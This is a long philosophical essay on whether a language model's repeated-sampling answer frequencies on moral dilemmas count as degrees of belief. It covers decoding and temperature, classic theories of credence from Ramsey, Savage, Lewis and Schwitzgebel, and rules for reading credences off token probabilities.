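# Whether a language model's randomly sampled verdicts amount to degrees of belief

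## What does it mean to call a model's answer frequencies a degree of belief?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Software around the network then writes an answer by drawing pieces at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Some researchers ask a question many times and report the share of responses that give a particular answer as the model's confidence in it. They do this mostly with questions of fact, where an answer key shows how often the confident answers are right, but also with moral questions, which have no agreed key. Whether such a share is a degree of belief depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what a degree of belief is.

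Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend to help a stranger. Each run starts with no record of the others and ends in a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong". A verdict's answer frequency is the share of runs that end in it. If 70 runs end in "wrong", that verdict has an answer frequency of 0.7.

This promise case is invented, but researchers run similar experiments. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas. Their running example asks whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. They treat the model's probability distribution over a seven-point answer scale as its "belief state". Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose probabilities, so they estimated its distribution from 20 repeated answers.

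Split verdicts are common enough to need explaining, but far from universal. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, had four models decide whom a robot should help first, 100 times for each prompt. They report that answers varied little from run to run when the robot had to favour either a larger or a smaller group. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions with five or seven possible answers to 19 model configurations, ten times each. The most common answer made up a median of 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question.

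The 70/30 split in the promise case has at least four possible explanations. The model may be 70 per cent confident that breaking the promise is wrong. It may instead be choosing, either by picking between two verdicts that rank equally or by mixing them in fixed proportions, as a goalkeeper mixes dives to the left and the right. Neither kind of choosing requires any doubt about the moral question. The split may also reproduce other people's disagreement. Perhaps seven in ten of the writers of the training text would condemn the breach, and the network has picked up the proportion without any stance of its own. Finally, the sampling settings may have produced the split, so that the same network would have answered 90/10 or 100/0 under other settings. These explanations can overlap. For instance, disagreement in the training text might have caused a state that now works as the model's own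 confidence.

### How a model produces a verdict

The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the prompt, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which makes them positive and sum to one. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and feeds the longer text back into the network. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David", and the next, conditional on "David", may give "Fincher".

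In the promise case, the answer might open with "Wrong" or "Not". If the score for "Wrong" is about 0.85 higher than the score for "Not", and every other token scores far lower, the probabilities are roughly 0.7 and 0.3. After "Not", the next token is almost certainly "wrong", so the random choice of the first token settles the verdict.

The network stays the same between runs. The variation comes from the decoder, the procedure outside the trained network that turns token probabilities into chosen text. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that supplies scores and a decoder that constructs a distribution over tokens from them, then either samples from it or takes its most probable member. A decoder that always takes the most probable token would return "wrong" in 100 runs out of 100 from the same scores. A decoder restricted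 to the smallest set of tokens whose joint probability exceeds 0.6 would do the same, because "Wrong" alone exceeds that threshold. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw, can raise or lower the share of "wrong" answers.

Engineers choose among these options based on what they want the text for. According to *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), a decoder needs random draws to mimic a distribution. Someone who only wants the single best answer may not need them.

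The network and the decoder together determine a stochastic output policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer given a prompt and the sampling settings. The 70 runs out of 100 give a rough estimate of one of these probabilities, since any true value between about 0.6 and 0.8 could easily have produced them.

Anyone who reads the counts should know that the network's arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable on a shared server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, run 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top token, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles at once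 affects the order in which it adds up numbers, and hence the rounding. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of the number of requests, all the texts were identical. If two verdicts are nearly tied, the server's load could therefore change which one the model gives.

The other complication is that many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists no way to switch this off. For such models, the probability of an answer is its average probability across all the chains of reasoning the model might have written, weighted by how likely each chain was. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. The random draw that decides the verdict may come early, at a word that steers the reasoning towards the dying friend or the stranger, and the verdict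 token's probability may be close to 1 by the time the model reaches it. A model can therefore split its verdicts 70/30 over 100 runs and still look nearly certain at the end of each run.

### Credence, full belief and beliefs about probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain is 70 per cent confident that it will. Full belief is all or nothing, and someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain may well decline to say outright that it will rain. The verdicts in the promise case are also all or nothing. Each run ends in "wrong" or "not wrong", and the figure 0.7 appears only in the tally of the runs.

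Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a rational agent whose only aim is to be right gives the answer in which it has the highest credence. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in "wrong" would then answer "wrong" every time. So a credence of 0.7 would not by itself produce a 70/30 split, and anyone who infers the credence from the split needs to explain why it would lead to one.

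A credence is also different from a belief that some chance or frequency has a certain value. Lennertz's *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) discusses Amy, who is 50 per cent confident that her package was delivered. Amy knows that the objective chance of delivery is now 0 or 1, because the delivery either happened or did not, so her 50 per cent confidence cannot be a belief that the chance is 50 per cent. Nor is it a belief about her own state of mind, since she is wondering about the package. Similarly, a model with a credence of 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong need not represent the wrongness as a matter of chance, or represent anything about its own runs. A model might also correctly predict its own 70/30 split, but that prediction would be a belief about its behaviour and would leave open what it believes about promises.

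Lennertz defends one version of the view that credences are thoughts about probability, where probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a proposition. The standard objection uses a variant of Amy's case in which a mathematician has told her that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and she cannot tell whether it is. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, so she should not believe that it supports delivery to degree 0.5, yet a middling credence seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that she can accept the middling figure as a guide to action without believing it. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the probability in question measures evidential support, not how often anyone gives a particular answer.

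Philosophers also disagree over whether a credence is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour or a summary of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute credences to models, they literally mean that the models have such inner states. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have these states but consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Three ways of assigning confidence to a model

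Keeling and Street sort the measuring techniques into three groups. Researchers can ask the model to state, as a number, how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can also ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, so that if 95 runs in 100 name Fincher, they credit the model with about 95 per cent confidence. Or they can give the model a statement to affirm or deny and read the probability it assigns to the token "True". In the first technique, the model can state its confidence in words instead of digits. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the scale.

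Counting sampled answers and reading token probabilities are closely related methods. When a one-token answer is sampled from the unmodified probabilities, its frequency converges on the token probability as the number of runs grows, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either measure. A confidence number that the model states is a separate behaviour and can differ from both.

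On factual questions, researchers compare the methods by calibration, the degree to which, for example, answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found token probabilities the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by answer frequencies, then verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. Matta and colleagues, who used open-ended questions and one reasoning model, got a calibration error of 0.25 from repeated answers and of 0.70 or more from each of the other two methods. Their token-probability method asked the model to check a finished answer, which is a different task from choosing among printed options, so the two rankings do not directly contradict each other. They do show that a model's measured confidence depends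 on the method used, even on questions with an answer key, which the promise case lacks.

Limits on access narrow the choice further. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message in which OpenAI's interface rejects requests for token probabilities from reasoning models. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, notes that the temperature a user sets has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Outsiders can still count such a model's answers, but they cannot test whether a 70/30 split would persist at other temperatures.

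### Evidence of a credence, or the credence itself

Saying that answer frequencies "amount to" degrees of belief can mean that they are evidence of those degrees of belief. On this reading, the model has some state of confidence, and the frequency tends to rise and fall with it. It can also mean that the frequency is the degree of belief, so that being 70 per cent confident that something is wrong is simply answering "wrong" with probability 0.7, and there is no further state to look for. This second claim has to be about the model's probability of giving each answer, not the count of answers sampled, because a model that someone runs once and then deletes gives too few answers for a meaningful frequency.

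Matta and colleagues distinguish *c*, the model's credence that an answer is correct, from *g*, the probability that a sampled response gives that answer. The uncertainty in *c* is about the world, while the randomness in *g* comes from the decoder. To infer one from the other, they need an assumption they call "sampling faithfulness", which is that *g* equals *c* at the temperature of the test. They observe that work on repeated sampling usually relies on this assumption without stating it. Even if the two numbers matched on every question, the frequency might still be only a perfect measure of the credence, not the credence itself.

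The claim that answer frequencies are evidence of a model's credences needs a mechanism, some reason why confidence inside the network should show up as a proportion of answers. Keeling and Street allow that sampling at temperature 1 from the full set of tokens removes the decoder's distortions, but they find no established mechanism even then. The claim that the frequencies are the credences needs no mechanism, but it implies that a user can change the model's credence by changing the temperature or rewording the question. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased factual prompts, the confidence they computed from repeated answers moved by 0.16 on average. They also found that on 31 per cent of two-step questions the model's answers were more consistent for the whole question than for its second step alone with the first step supplied, although the whole can't be more likely to be right than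 the part. If frequencies are only evidence of credences, such results could mean that they are a poor measure, but if they are the credences, the model's beliefs themselves are incoherent.

The difference matters when a model acts. An agent with a credence can weigh it against the stakes. Suppose breaking the promise is wrong with probability 0.7, and a wrongful breach is exactly as bad as a needless failure to help the stranger. Breaking the promise then has an expected badness of 0.7 and keeping it 0.3, so the agent keeps it. If the failure to help were five times as bad, keeping the promise would have an expected badness of 1.5, and the agent would break it while still thinking the breach probably wrong. An agent that acts on a randomly sampled verdict doesn't do this weighing. It breaks the promise in three runs out of ten, unless the stakes happen to change how often it samples each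 verdict.

A designer could feed the 0.7 into the calculation from outside, but this makes sense only if the number measures the model's confidence. If it records the share of writers who condemn the breach, the calculation treats that share as the probability that they are right, which would need an argument. If it reflects the sampling settings, an engineer who lowers the temperature to get tidier prose would unintentionally make the agent more certain about morality.

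In one scenario that Ng and Kasneci gave their models, a robot evacuating a hotel must help either three wheelchair users or one. Suppose a model sends the robot to the three in 70 of 100 runs. If the split reflects doubt, the robot has a reason to hand the decision to a person or a stronger model where time allows. If the split is a deliberate lottery to give the lone guest a chance, handing over the decision would defeat the lottery's purpose.

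## What makes something a degree of belief on dispositional and functionalist theories?

Philosophers developed most theories of credence before language models existed, to explain how people act when they are unsure. According to Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, these theories share the core idea that an agent's credences reflect how plausible different possibilities seem to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with its desires to guide its choices. The older theories start from action, but Icard proposes that a credence can be an internal model's propensity to produce certain samples, which would make it much more like an answer frequency.

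### Action, bets and preferences

In an essay published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He proposed as a law of psychology that when someone doubts a proposition, she multiplies the value of every good or bad outcome that depends on it by the same fraction, which is her degree of belief. If her credence in rain is 0.7, she gives a soaked coat and a watered garden each 0.7 of the weight she would give them if rain were certain.

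A bet can reveal the fraction, as Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, explains. Suppose Sally wants money, and a bet pays her $1 if a proposition *p* is true and nothing otherwise. Writing U for how much she values something, her credence in *p* is

P(*p*) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

If the bet's value to her lies two thirds of the way from nothing to the dollar, her credence in *p* is 2/3.

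The formula needs a scale of value that doesn't depend on her credences. Ramsey's solution starts from a proposition she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin landed heads. Suppose she prefers prize *a* to prize *b*, but is indifferent between "*a* on heads, *b* on tails" and "*b* on heads, *a* on tails". Her credence in heads must then be one half. She can now use the coin to compare differences in value. If she is indifferent between "*a* on heads, *d* on tails" and "*b* on heads, *c* on tails", the gap between *a* and *b* equals the gap between *c* and *d*. Enough such comparisons produce a scale of value, and the betting formula then gives her other credences.

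The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's credences with the odds at which she regards bets as fair. On his account, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain regards 70 cents as the fair price of a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. Berkovitz notes that de Finetti thought no objective interpretation of probability made sense, and so rejected the idea that credences are guesses about objective probabilities.

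The odds a person considers fair can be incoherent. Someone who pays 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.10 to collect $1 whatever the weather. Answer frequencies can't be incoherent in this way. Each run in the promise case ends in exactly one of two verdicts, so the shares of "wrong" and "not wrong" always add up to 1, and that sum is no evidence that the model has coherent credences.

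The American statistician Leonard Savage, in a book of 1954, derived credences from preferences among whole courses of action. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates the theory with a bread distributor who must order tomorrow's loaves tonight. Grocers buy less when it rains, so his profit depends on the weather as well as on the order:

| Order | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry |
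|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

A seller who was certain of rain would order 700 loaves, and if he were certain of dry weather he would order 900. He has a reason to order 800 only if he is in doubt. If he only wants the highest expected profit, 800 is the best order when his credence in rain is between about 0.56 and 0.6.

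Savage laid down seven axioms for preferences. They require, for instance, that an agent can rank any two courses of action, and that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If an agent's preferences satisfy all seven, the agent ranks actions by expected utility, and only one set of credences fits the ranking. Suppes objects that two of the axioms are not demands of rationality. One excludes an agent who values all outcomes equally. The other requires the agent to distinguish events of ever smaller probability, which Savage defended by imagining a coin that the agent believes to be fair over any number of tosses. Suppes doubts that a patient deciding whether to have major surgery would be helped by thinking about coin tosses, and sees nothing irrational in doing without them. He therefore prefers to measure beliefs inexactly, by upper and lower probabilities. The distributor's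 order of 800 loaves similarly places his credence within a range and gives no exact figure.

### Credences without preferences

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek published objections to defining credences by bets or preferences. The best known concerns a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest and not K2, but is indifferent among all things, so he prefers no bet to any other. If such a monk is conceivable, having a credence cannot consist in having certain preferences. Elliott develops the objection by imagining two such monks with different credences. Their preferences are identical, so nobody could infer the difference in their credences from their actual preferences.

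Elliott thinks that agents with ordinary desires raise the same problem, so it doesn't help to object that nobody could be that indifferent and that even a monk would rather avoid a kick in the shins. If the bread distributor's only relevant preferences are among the three orders, and he prefers 700 loaves to 800 and 800 to 900, his credence in rain could be 0.65 or 0.95. Savage's theory avoids such cases only by assuming a far richer set of preferences than most agents have.

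Bets are also flawed as measures of belief because offering one can change the bettor's expectations, as *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) discusses. Someone who stands to win a large sum if she sleeps well tonight may lie awake thinking about the money. The odds she accepts then reflect her chances of sleeping well with the bet in place, which may be worse than before the offer. With a language model, a researcher has to write the offer into the prompt, so the model's answer to a bet about the promise might reveal little about its state when it answered the plain question.

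These objections damage behaviourist readings of the theories, on which a credence is just the agent's preferences or choices. They do less harm to mentalist readings, because an inner state that helps to cause preferences can exist without those preferences. Elliott argues that Ramsey's essay supports a mentalist reading, since Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it. Ramsey later moved away from this psychological account. According to Cambridge University's catalogue, his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* instead treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

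### Interpreters and functional roles

David Lewis held that the correct assignment of credences and desires to a person is the one that makes the best overall sense of her. In Elliott's reconstruction, an interpreter looking for this assignment follows two main principles. Rationalisation favours assignments on which her behaviour serves her desires, given her credences. Charity favours credences that would be reasonable given the evidence she has encountered over her life, and desires that make sense for a creature of her kind.

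Lewis later extended rationalisation to behaviour that has not happened, so a good assignment of beliefs and desires must also fit what a person would do after learning something new. He then moved away from interpreting individuals one at a time. On this later view, we interpret an inner state by what it does in typical members of a kind, so a "madman" can have a belief that fails to produce the usual behaviour in him. It's not obvious which kind is relevant for a language model. It might be the network, the network together with its decoder, or a larger family of models, and the choice could change which behaviour counts as typical.

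Lewis's later view is a form of functionalism, on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A credence in rain is a state that dark clouds tend to strengthen, that affects other beliefs, and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. What the state is made of doesn't matter, so a network could have credences if it had states with the right causes and effects.

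Elliott uses functionalism to answer the problem of the monk. He imagines Robo, a transparent robot with one compartment for beliefs and one for desires. Its designers built it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory, but onlookers don't know which setting stands for which belief or desire. Watching Robo's choices is not enough to find out, because quite different pairs of settings can produce the same preferences. The onlookers instead work out what Robo would prefer if its belief setting stayed the same while its desire setting changed. They do this for every belief setting and compare the results with what the decision theory predicts for each possible set of credences.

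The method works because any two different credences would lead to different preferences under some set of desires. Suppose that one agent has a credence of 0.7 in *p*, another has 0.6, and both value one prize at 1, another at 0 and a third at 0.7. The first agent is indifferent between the third prize and a gamble that yields the best prize if *p* is true and the worst if it is false. The second agent values the gamble at only 0.6, so prefers the third prize. Two monks with different credences would also differ in their preferences if they acquired desires like these. Their credences are therefore still connected to preference, even though their actual preferences don't show it.

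Robo is an easy case because its designers guaranteed that it has states of the right kind. Elliott accepts that human beings fit any decision theory only roughly. He also accepts the philosopher David Christensen's objection that credences do many things besides shape preferences. A guest's confidence that people will like her may help her do well at a party, and an athlete's doubts may spoil his performance. Elliott responds by weighting the roles. In his toy example, three roles are worth three points, two points and one point, and a state needs at least four points to qualify. The three-point role is necessary, because the other two add up to only three, but it is not sufficient. Elliott thinks that guiding preferences is roughly like the three-point role among the roles of a credence.

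Elliott's main reason for tying credences to preferences is that preferences explain why credences have numbers at all. In the betting formula, a credence of 0.7 marks a position between the values of two outcomes. An answer frequency would measure a credence in Elliott's sense only if it were connected to how the model weighs outcomes.

### Schwitzgebel's dispositional profile

On functionalist theories, a belief is a state that plays a certain role. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional theory, on which believing is nothing more than having enough of the right dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) compares beliefs with character traits. Being hot-tempered, for example, is just a matter of tending to respond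 angrily to small provocations and to cool off slowly.

His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the associated dispositions are behavioural, such as saying that there is beer or going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. It is more accurate to describe someone as having the belief the more of these dispositions she has and the more central they are.

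Failing to show a disposition that usually goes with a belief does not always count against having the belief. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a guest because he is stingy, or because a gunman has told him to. Schwitzgebel excuses these denials because they occur only in special circumstances. If the guest or the gunman left, Joe would behave like anyone else who believed that there was beer. A sincere denial with no such explanation does count against the belief, because it makes it likely that Joe also lacks other dispositions that go with the belief.

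Some people fit a profile only in part. Joe may know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but think that Budweiser isn't beer. Schwitzgebel regards this as an in-between case, in which it is not quite right to say either that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge or that he doesn't. Self-deception, forgetfulness and gradual learning also produce in-between cases. These cases need not involve a middling credence. A weather forecaster who is 70 per cent confident of rain may speak, plan and bet consistently with that confidence, while a self-deceived person may sound certain in company but act otherwise at home. A model with split verdicts could be more like the self-deceived person than the forecaster.

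He has since applied the account to language models. Since the account concerns how a system acts and reacts, he thinks one might not need to examine a model's architecture to decide whether it has beliefs. Phenomenal dispositions are an obstacle, because it is unclear whether a model has experiences. He therefore defines a weaker notion, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, often relies on it when it bears on other topics, rarely denies it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. He suggested that GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital of France. The model resisted his suggestion that the capital was Nice, and used the fact when proposing destinations to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. Its answers about cobalt's place in the periodic table were much less consistent, and he did not credit it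 with a belief* about that.

In 30 of 100 runs of the promise case, the model denies that the breach is wrong. That is too often to count as "rarely", so the model probably doesn't believe* that breaking the promise is wrong. One could plausibly blame the decoder for the 30 denials, as one excuses Joe by pointing to the gunman, if the model otherwise treated the breach as wrong in those runs, for instance by advising an apology to the friend's family. If it went on to defend the breach and gave advice to match, the departure would extend beyond one unlucky word.

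### A chance of asserting and a disposition to moderate

A credence of 0.7 differs from a 0.7 chance of asserting a claim outright, which is a single disposition with a chancy outcome. The credence is a multi-track disposition, meaning that it shows itself in many kinds of response, and it makes those responses moderate. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that breaking the promise is wrong will tend to say that it is "probably" wrong. She may look for further considerations before acting, and she will be somewhat surprised, though not astonished, to meet a decisive argument on the other side. Her uncertainty therefore shows on a single occasion, without repeated questioning.

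Having a credence of 0.58 in rain can lead to different actions than having a 0.58 chance of judging that it will rain. If the bread distributor's credence in rain is 0.58, he orders 800 loaves. Suppose instead that a machine prints "rain" with probability 0.58 and "dry" otherwise, and a clerk treats each printout as certain. The clerk orders 700 loaves when the machine prints "rain" and 900 when it prints "dry". Over many evenings these orders average about 784 loaves, which is close to the distributor's order, although the clerk never orders an amount between 700 and 900.

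Betting would also distinguish an agent with a credence of 0.7 from one that draws a verdict at random and acts on it with full confidence. Suppose that a bet pays a dollar if breaking the promise is wrong, and that someone could settle the question. The first agent buys the bet at 60 cents and refuses it at 80, while the second buys it at either price in 70 per cent of runs. The highest price the second agent would pay still averages 70 cents, the same as the first agent's, because it would pay up to a dollar in 70 per cent of runs and nothing in the rest. Averaging the highest price over runs therefore hides the difference, so a researcher has to compare choices at different prices.

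A chance of asserting something could still be one part of a credence. Schwitzgebel allows that a disposition may only make a response likely, so an agent with a middling credence might also vary in what it asserts. The question in the promise case permits only two answers, so a model that would have written "probably wrong" has to pick one of them. The absence of hedged answers from the 100 runs is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a credence, but it also means we can't use the runs to distinguish a credence from a mere chance of asserting something.

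### A new judgement in each run

Another possibility is that the model does form beliefs about the promise, but 0.7 is not the degree of any of them. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. Someone who is thinking about lunch still believes that her sister lives in Leeds, and only has to call that belief to mind. But she may never have considered whether her sister's street has more than nine houses. If someone asked, she would think of the street and immediately come to believe that it does. Until then, she has only a disposition to believe it.

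A model might similarly have no view about the promise before a run begins. During the run it works through the case and reaches a full judgement, which is "wrong" in 70 runs and "not wrong" in 30. The 0.7 would then be the chance of forming the belief that it is wrong. A person's conclusion can also depend on whether she happens to think first of the dying friend or of the stranger. She may feel no doubt once she has decided, although she could easily have decided the other way. This account fits models that reason in writing before they answer, because an early random word can change the rest of the reasoning.

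A full judgement should affect more than the verdict itself. Later in the same conversation, the model should draw conclusions from it, give advice that fits it and treat the opposite view as mistaken. An assertion produced merely by chance need not have these effects. But consistency within a conversation is weak evidence of a judgement, because a model that has answered "wrong" may stay consistent with that answer simply because text that opens with a verdict usually goes on to support it. It would be stronger evidence if the judgement led the model to notice a relevant fact or change a plan without any reminder of its earlier answer.

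### What follows if the frequency is all we know

Suppose a researcher knows only that the model answered "wrong" in 70 of 100 runs. De Finetti's theory then yields no credence, because the model has not priced any bets. Ramsey's and Savage's theories could apply if the researcher treated each verdict as a choice and assumed that the model wants to be right and values a correct "wrong" and a correct "not wrong" equally. But an agent whose choice varies between two options, with the same evidence and desires, would normally count as indifferent between them, which here implies a credence of 0.5. Read strictly, both theories would also give 0.5 for a 90/10 split.

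The model might instead prefer the likelier answer but choose noisily. On a common account of noisy choice, the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over another equals the difference in their expected value multiplied by a sensitivity. If a correct verdict earns one point and an incorrect one earns none, a 70/30 split in favor of "wrong" implies a credence in "wrong" of about 0.92 at a sensitivity of 1, but about 0.54 at a sensitivity of 10. The researcher therefore can't infer a credence from the split without knowing the sensitivity, which can't be determined from the split alone.

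A Lewisian interpreter has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The 70 verdicts fit a credence of 0.7 and a habit of answering in proportion to it, but they also fit a credence of 0.54 with little noise, or a new judgement in each run. To choose among these, the interpreter would look at what else the model does and how it responds to evidence. A functionalist would also ask whether some state of the network, or of the network and decoder together, strengthens with reasons against the breach and carries more or less weight as the stakes change. It is also disputed whether that state must be found inside the network or can be inferred from behaviour.

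On Schwitzgebel's account, the frequency describes one verbal disposition out of many. It is good evidence that the model doesn't fit the profile of someone who firmly believes the breach is wrong. But the profile of someone who is 70 per cent confident consists mostly of responses that the experiment didn't test, so the frequency gives little reason to think the model has or lacks that confidence.

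## Can a degree of belief be read off output probabilities, given that temperature changes them?

A researcher with access to the network's scores doesn't need to run the promise case 100 times, because the scores give the exact probability of each possible next token, which the runs only estimate. But each of these is the probability that a certain piece of text comes next, whereas a credence concerns a proposition, which people can word in many ways. Keeling and Street argue that deriving credences from token probabilities requires a bridge principle, a rule for converting one into the other. They examine three such rules and reject them all.

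### From tokens to propositions

Suppose the prompt is "Is it wrong to break the promise?" and the network gives these probabilities for the first token of the answer:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 |
| Sure | 0.14 |
| No | 0.20 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| All others | 0.12 |

On the simple bridge principle, the model's credence that the breach is wrong is the probability of "Yes", here 0.42. Keeling and Street object that "Sure" would affirm the same thing, so counting only "Yes" is arbitrary. The additive principle therefore adds the probabilities of "Yes" and its synonyms, which gives 0.56.

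But networks also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". If we add up the denials in the same way, the model has a credence of 0.56 that the breach is wrong and 0.20 that it isn't, which comes to only 0.76. And if "Basingstoke" became more probable at the expense of affirmations and denials in equal proportion, the model would count as less confident that the breach is wrong, although the balance between the two had not changed. The normalised principle avoids this by dividing the affirmations by the affirmations and denials together:

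0.56 / (0.56 + 0.20) ≈ 0.74.

This still leaves out "Probably". Keeling and Street argue that we may ignore "triangle" because it expresses no attitude to the proposition. But "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" all express one, so if we count "Yes" because of what it means, we have no good reason to ignore them.

Including "Probably" would mix two scales, because the network gives a 12 per cent probability to a word that expresses a middling confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them. One could try averaging the confidence that each answer expresses, weighted by the answer's probability. If "Yes" and "Sure" express a credence of 1, "Probably" 0.7 and "No" 0, the average over these answers is about 0.73. But people often say "yes" when they are only fairly sure. If "Yes" and "Sure" express 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the average drops to 0.69, and we can't work out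 from the token probabilities which values to use.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a rule with the same form as the normalised principle, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They imagine asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and write as(*p*) for the total probability of all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". The total probability of all the ways of dissenting is ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

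cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

In the example, this again gives 0.74. In practice, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68. They prefer not to force the model to answer "yes" or "no", because an added instruction changes the text the network is continuing, and a constraint on the output changes the model. The promise case does force the choice, so on their view it measures a slightly different situation.

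They also justify leaving out hedges by reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as "*p*, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half assents and the second half comments on the model's own state. There is good reason to keep hedges separate from credences, because a model works better when the two match, and nobody could fully test whether they match if the hedges helped to define the credences. But their reading doesn't work for "Probably", since someone who says "probably *p*" hasn't asserted *p*. If a model answered "Probably" 95 per cent of the time, "Yes" 4.9 per cent and "No" 0.1 per cent, the rule would give it a credence of 0.98, although it almost never goes further than "probably".

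Refusals raise a similar problem. A model may reply that as an AI it cannot address such issues. Hofweber and colleagues drop these replies from the ratio because they may have nothing to do with what the model believes. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 and divides its remaining answers 70/30 therefore gets the same credence as one that always answers and divides its answers 70/30. This matters more for moral questions than for questions about film directors if developers train models to avoid taking sides on moral questions.

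The rule covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It would fail for a model that had learned to lie, and they doubt that anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. They also hold that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence, or when it conflicts with weaker beliefs, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Of two models with a ratio of 0.74, one might stay near that figure when given a counterargument while the other drops to 0.3. If strength of belief includes this resistance, the ratio is better treated as evidence of a credence than as its definition.

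### Paraphrase and negation

Even a perfect list of assents and dissents would not settle how to word the question. Keeling and Street point out that models can give different output probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which are two wordings of the same question. Any rule that relies on one prompt arbitrarily favours its wording. Hofweber and colleagues fix the frame "Is it the case that *p*?", but someone still has to put *p* into words. "Breaking the promise is wrong" and "it is wrong to break the promise" might produce ratios of 0.74 and 0.65. The rule would then assign two credences to one proposition, so it would be measuring attitudes to sentences rather than to propositions.

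Averaging over many wordings might help. Keeling and Street consider a variant of repeated sampling for this purpose, but they would want an independent reason to think that such a measure reflects the model's credence. The average would also depend on which wordings the researcher included and how they were weighted. Matta and colleagues instead define credence over classes of answers with the same meaning, so paraphrased answers have the same credence by construction. This gives credence the right kind of object, but its link to what the model writes then depends entirely on their assumption that the model samples answers in proportion to its credences.

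*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats wording as part of the experimental design. It uses the model's distribution over verbal responses as indirect evidence of a posterior, a probability that takes some given evidence into account. The experimenter fixes in advance several ways of presenting the evidence and combines each with every evidence scenario to see how far the responses depend on the presentation. To convert the responses into credences, however, a researcher would need cases where the right posterior is known, and there is no agreed posterior for the wrongness of breaking a promise.

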